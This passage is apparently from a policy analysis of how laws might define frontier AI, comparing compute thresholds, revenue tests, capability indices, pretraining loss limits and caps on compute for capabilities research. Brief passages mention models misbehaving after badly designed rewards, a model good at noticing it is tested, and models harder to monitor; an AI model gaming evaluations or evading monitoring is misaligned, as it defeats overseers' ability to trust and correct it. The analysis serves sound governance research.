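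A law could also define the frontier by time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The paper acknowledges that this definition would cover very few systems if progress slowed down, and many if it sped up. A compute version would set the threshold at the size of the largest run a year earlier. If the largest runs grow fivefold each year, the threshold is a fifth of today's largest run. If they stopped growing, the threshold would rise to their size, leaving nearly every model outside the regulator's view just as competitors were matching the leading developers.

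Brundage and colleagues note that proxies such as computing power can be more predictable for companies, which is one reason laws use them. A relative threshold loses some of that predictability. The uncertainty mostly favours companies, because the largest run to date can only grow, so a company that prepares for today's threshold will not face an unexpected duty unless the regulator corrects an estimate. But a company could also avoid duties by delaying a run. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 in about five months, and a company could escape the duties on a 10^26 run by waiting that long. An enormous run by one company would also raise the threshold enough to exempt most of its rivals.

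### Light duties below, heavier duties above

A tiered law has more than one threshold and attaches stricter duties to the higher ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes one such proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The act would require developers of lower-compute models to register them in advance and run benchmarks. Developers of higher-compute models would have to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment. Some proposals add a third threshold and ban training above it, with narrow exceptions.

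Tiers reduce the regulator's work when a threshold covers too many models. Suppose, using invented durations, that registering a model between 10^25 and 10^26 operations takes one week of staff time and fully assessing a model above 10^26 takes 50. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026, of which 17 are also above 10^26. The regulator would need 865 weeks of work, compared with 1,600 if every model above 10^25 needed a full assessment. By 2028, the figures are 48 and 34 models, and the work rises to 1,714 weeks, compared with 2,400. The saving shrinks from 46% to 29% because a larger share of the models passes the upper threshold, so tiers with fixed thresholds also become outdated.

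The main advantage of having separate thresholds for registration and assessment is that a legislature can adjust each one independently. It could lower the registration threshold as algorithms improve and raise the assessment threshold as the largest training runs grow. It would then keep track of models with a given capability without having to assess them all.

The rules are weakest for models between the two thresholds. A model there could be as dangerous as those that prompted the law, yet its developer would only have to fill in a form. The regulator therefore needs the power to move a model up a tier. *Certified Safe* proposes a single threshold of 10^26 for its approval process, but would give the regulator similar discretion. The regulator could include models slightly below the threshold, or smaller ones with a new type of design, and could be less strict with models that posed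 less risk, judging partly by the company's record.

Each boundary also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations might cut it to 9.9 × 10^25 to avoid a 50-week assessment, or divide the work between several companies. Some researchers have suggested monitoring compute use below the thresholds to detect these tactics. Registration would give the regulator some of that information, along with the compute figures that a relative threshold requires.

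### A lower number with a second condition

Adding a condition about the developer is the most direct way to deal with both trends. The compute threshold can then fall as algorithms improve, while the added condition exempts the small developers that the law would otherwise cover.

The condition must not depend on the cost of the training run. SB 1047 had such a test, which would have undone most of the effect of a lower compute threshold. A test of the company's yearly revenue avoids this problem because it still covers a large company whose model was cheap to train. It also needs little updating, since at 3% inflation a $500 million limit loses about 14% of its value in five years.

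A revenue test alone would miss well-funded start-ups with few customers. The law could cover them with a second, higher compute threshold that applies to everyone:

covered if (C > L and revenue > $500 million) or C > H

L is the lower threshold and H the higher one. Suppose L starts at 10^25 in 2027 and falls threefold a year, while H rises with chip performance so that a run at H always costs $100 million. In 2030, L would be 3.7 × 10^23 and H about 1.6 × 10^26. The law would then treat four models as follows:

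| Developer in 2030 | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 10^24 | $620,000 | No |
| Large company, distilled model | 10^24 | $620,000 | Yes |
| Start-up with little revenue | 10^25 | $6.2 million | No |
| Well-funded start-up with little revenue | 2 × 10^26 | $123 million | Yes |

Lowering L no longer burdens the university, and raising H no longer exempts the large company. The start-up in the third row remains a gap in coverage. Its model would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 operations to train in 2027 if g is 3, and 10^28 if g is 10. If all models above L had to be registered, the regulator would at least know that this one exists.

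Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with two other measures. Capability tests could identify a very capable model from a small company, but only after training. The number of users could identify models whose accidents would affect many people. The EU AI Act already lists users among the criteria for designating a model, and presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users. But nobody knows the number of users before release, and it is a poor measure of the danger from a model that is stolen or used only internally.

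These combinations suit filters but not caps. Exempting a small developer from a filter usually means that the regulator knows less about a model that is probably harmless. But a model too dangerous for a large company to train is just as dangerous if a small one trains it, so governments that want a cap have to lower it for everyone and accept the cost of enforcing it.

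## Measures that could replace training compute

Adjusting a compute threshold is useful only if training compute still indicates capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 paper that linked compute to loss, gives reasons to look for another measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan now thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run, though its other work would still need enormous computing power.

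Ideally, a replacement would let developers know before training whether the rule applied, let outsiders verify the figure, be hard for companies to game, and have a threshold that went out of date slowly. Training compute lets developers know in advance and is fairly easy to verify and fairly hard to game, but its thresholds go out of date quickly.

### The size of the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that governments should regulate frontier developers as companies, not model by model. The rules would apply based on a feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development. Both also contributed to the auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues, which recommends examining a company's practices as a whole. An auditor who looks at only one model can miss weak security, or a dangerous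 model that the company uses only internally.

A company-level trigger suits the way developers now build models. It covers a distilled model as well as its teacher, and it applies whether the company spends its compute on pretraining or reinforcement learning. A company knows its research budget before it starts a training run, and financial auditors already check its accounts. Revenue, which SB 53 uses alongside compute, is even easier to check than a research budget, but it depends more on how well the company sells its products.

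The main risk of a spending threshold is missing small developers with capable models. If the threshold were $1 billion a year spent on computing for research and development, OpenAI would have been well above it in 2024, while Z.ai and MiniMax would have been far below it.

If the aim is to cover a fixed level of danger, a spending trigger goes out of date even faster than a compute threshold, because cheaper chips weaken it as well. With a g of 10 and performance per dollar growing by 49% a year, the cost of training a model with a given capability falls about 15-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could match the leader's present model after

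ln 10 / ln 14.9 ≈ 0.85 years

or about ten months, compared with a year for a tenfold margin in compute. This assumes that research gets cheaper as fast as training does, which is probably too fast for a company that has to find its own methods.

A spending trigger lasts much longer if the aim is only to cover the leading companies, since their spending keeps rising. The more likely problem is then that it also covers companies it shouldn't. A carmaker might spend $1 billion a year on self-driving software without ever training a general-purpose model, so the law would also need to specify which kinds of AI spending count.

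### Scores on a capability index

A legislature could instead regulate any model that scores above a fixed number on a capability index. A model's score reflects gains from better algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning, however much compute they use, so the regulator would not need to know g. The rule would gradually cover smaller developers, as a threshold in effective compute would.

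The alternative is a relative definition, such as the one Brundage and colleagues use, which covers models no more than one year behind the best. In December 2026 this would include the leading open-weight model, however little compute its training took.

Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal benchmarks, show that the definition covers a wider range of capability when progress is faster. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 153 on that index, and 机器之心 gives 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model in December. If the two scores are comparable, the definition would extend to at least 26 points below the best model. At the rate Anthropic measured before 2026, it would have extended only about 15.5 points below, which is one year of progress at that rate.

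Either version needs tests that are still difficult for the best models. An index can add harder benchmarks, but someone has to write them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

If a model can be scored only after training, the delay is tolerable for a filter, because the company can still assess the model before releasing it. The delay nearly rules out using the score for a cap, because the forbidden model already exists when it is measured. Tests at set points during training would help, but reinforcement learning can raise the score a great deal near the end.

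Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but a regulatory trigger based on those scores gives them a reason to want low ones. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks the two incentives partly offset each other, because a company that wants a lower score has to make its product worse or misreport the result, and auditors have a good chance of catching a false report. The argument is weaker for models that a company uses only internally, since it has no customers to impress with them.

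A score is also not a measure of harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, would base thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons on expected harm. For each type of attack they calculate

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

with and without AI, and the difference is AI's contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the attempts from 1,000 to 2,000 and the chance of success from 1% to 2%, and that each success does $1 million of damage. Expected harm rises from $10 million to $40 million, so AI adds $30 million. The result then goes up or down depending on who can use the model. Open weights can count for more than access through a public service, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

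This approach has the advantage of accounting for better defenses, which no compute threshold does. If defenders get better at stopping attacks, the chance of success falls, and the same model counts as less dangerous. But it needs far more information than a compute threshold does. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical estimate.

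### A sudden jump in progress

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a test based on the speed of AI progress. A regulator would choose a measure of progress, establish its usual trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They chose this approach because automated research has no single path to harm but could make many other risks worse.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how such a test might work. The measure is Anthropic's index, which usually rises by about 15.5 points a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates of how much progress sped up, which depend on when the new trend is assumed to have started. The last row uses approximate scores of 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, which came out 61 days later.

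| Comparison | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trend starts at Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| New trend starts at Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview only | 15.7 | 48 | 3.0 |

If the rule took effect when progress doubled, Mythos Preview would fall just short of triggering it on the first row and would easily trigger it on the other two. Anthropic also found that the model was 5.8 points above a line through eight earlier models. The line rises 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, a later and less capable model, was only one point above the line. A regulator would therefore have to fix the starting date and the method in advance, and decide whether a single outlier is enough to trigger the rule.

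Even a clear break in the trend may not mean that AI has begun to speed up research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that its writer has continued to add to, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, its adoption of an ordinary training method would have triggered a test meant to detect automated research.

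The choice of baseline also matters, because the best index score began to rise faster in April 2024. If the baseline ends before then, the rate of progress has already almost doubled. If it starts afterwards, the rate has to double again, to nearly four times the original, before the rule applies. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a smaller speedup of 40% in October 2024 in METR's measure, which is based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

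The test would also need scores for unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that scores across three internal Anthropic models rose from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November. That is a rate of 42 points a year, 2.7 times the old trend if the scale has not changed. Testing only public models would have missed the latest part of this rise.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that developers can take partway through training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare their models by pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. The model reads a text it has not seen before, and for each token one records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over n tokens,

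loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10%, its loss would be (0.22 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 ≈ 1.07. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 40% and 47% for the correct token.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Loss, from which perplexity is calculated, sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks. Companies can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and forecast it even earlier from smaller runs. Because better pretraining methods lower the loss, a company can't use them to get a stronger base model past a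 loss limit, as it can with a compute limit.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and an argument against relying on loss alone. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 give these figures, with scores from Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
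| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet each have a loss of 0.279 in Anthropic's units, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

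A loss limit can therefore go out of date without anyone crossing it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time, apart from GPT-4.5.

Loss has since become more informative about OpenAI's progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A limit set 0.03 below the best model's loss would have taken 16 months to reach at the old rate and takes a little over two months at the new one. However, the data come from 13 models and a small sample of code, and Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is an artefact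 of the measurement.

Gaming is a bigger problem for pretraining loss than for a capability score. Customers don't choose a model by its loss, so a company would suffer little if the figure looked worse than it should. It may also be unclear what counts as gaming, since a company can have good reasons to train a model for something other than predicting the next token. The published figures also can't be compared between companies, because each company used its own data and units.

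Kaplan also objects on safety grounds. If companies can't improve pretraining, they may put smaller base models through more intense reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Anthropic compared four recent models that had gone through similar post-training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan admits, because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. But models with lower loss can also do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

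The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more favourable to Pachocki's proposal. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude that a limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI development. They think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for comparing companies, and that auditors who read the training code would notice blatant gaming. Like Kaplan, they worry about reinforcement learning, because existing base models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training.

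They also worry about an *overhang*, meaning progress that companies make but do not use while the limit is in force. If pretraining methods became ten times as efficient during a one-year limit, a company that then broke the limit could immediately train a model that would have taken ten times as much compute a year earlier. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. Even without those restrictions, they think a temporary limit helps unless the later catch-up does more harm than the delay did good.

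### Limits on how companies use compute

Governments could also limit what a company does with its computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), another proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have companies log every job on their chips, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, including safety. The rest goes to filters against misuse or sits idle.

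The second step is to cap the share that goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't think a year is enough to make AI safe, and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

Some arithmetic shows why a share cap buys time without stopping progress. A company that goes from 64% to 15% cuts its capabilities research to less than a quarter. But the cap limits a proportion, and the company's total compute keeps growing. If the total grows fourfold a year, capabilities research is back to its original size after

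ln(64/15) / ln 4 ≈ 1.05 years

and if it grows 2.5-fold a year, after 1.6 years. To hold research at a constant size with fourfold growth, a regulator would have to reduce the cap from 15% to under 4% after one year and under 1% after two. Each operation would also achieve more as methods improved, though probably more slowly than without the cap, because companies would run fewer experiments.

The cap leaves a company free to earn money with the chips it already has. It also covers experiments and reinforcement learning, which thresholds on individual models handle badly.

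Capabilities research is hard to define. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit that many cases are borderline. Some of the computing used to serve customers also counts, because companies train on the resulting conversations.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposes requiring companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would not have to judge whether a project was about safety, because a company would gain little from passing off capabilities work as safety research if it had to publish the results. The government would regularly measure capabilities and adjust the percentages.

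Two of their other options don't restrict compute. One would make companies wait, perhaps for nine months after training ends, before using a model for AI research. The other would have independent assessors estimate risk and would set a maximum level, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which adds up to about 11% over a year. Lifland and colleagues consider a risk limit the best option if a government can run it well, but also the most vulnerable to incompetence or abuse, because the estimates are subjective.

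Any limit on the use of compute needs auditors with access to a company's internal records. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. A determined company might therefore mislead an auditor about how it used its chips, although it would have to falsify detailed logs consistently and keep its staff quiet.

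California may try a version of this idea. In December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it would limit the share of computing power the largest AI companies can use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. The bill would target the five fastest-moving companies and require independently verified monthly safety reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package from the same day that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans.

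Quarterly adjustment by an agency would avoid most of the delay built into SB 53. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year gains about 41% in a quarter, which is a manageable error. Choosing which companies to cover could cause more trouble. Limiting coverage to five companies keeps the state's workload predictable, but a company catching up from far behind can advance faster than the leader. Depending on how the bill measures speed, it could cover that company and leave out a slower one with a more dangerous model.

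### How the measures compare

| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders verify it? | Hard to game? | Slow to go out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Mostly, from chip-hours | Fairly | No |
| Company spending or revenue | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Fairly, if the law defines AI research | Yes for covering the leaders, no for a fixed danger |
| Fixed index score | No | Yes, with access to the model | Fairly for products, less so for internal models | Yes, if new tests replace old ones |
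| No more than a year behind the best | No | Yes, with access to the leading models | As for a fixed score | Yes for covering the frontier, no for a fixed danger |
| Rate of progress | No | Only with scores for internal models | Only if the law fixes the baseline | Uncertain, because the usual rate changes |
| Pretraining loss | Partly, from forecasts | Only with access to the base model | No | Only if post-training stops adding much |
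| Share of compute for capabilities research | Yes | Only with auditors inside the company | Depends on how auditors classify the work | No, because total compute grows |

The first and last tests are hard to meet together. Before training, a developer knows how much money, how many chips or how many operations it will use, but a given amount of any of these produces more capability every year. An index score keeps its meaning better because it measures the result, but the result comes too late for a rule that is supposed to prevent training. Loss comes closest to meeting both tests, and would be a much better candidate if companies had not learned to improve models so much after pretraining.

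A law can use different measures for different decisions. A spending trigger could determine which companies have to let evaluators in, and capability scores could determine what those companies must do with a particular model. Developers would know well in advance that the law covered them, and the regulator could wait for test results before imposing the expensive duties. Kaplan's proposal also combines measures. According to Faisal, it would track a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and independent evaluators inside the companies would check the figures.

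Such a combination could still miss models trained by small developers. A company below the spending trigger has no evaluators inside it, so outsiders might not learn that it has trained a high-scoring model until it releases the model. Regulators could test open-weight models and public services without the developer's cooperation, but they would not know about a small company's internal model unless the company had to register its training runs. The simplest trigger for registration is still training compute.
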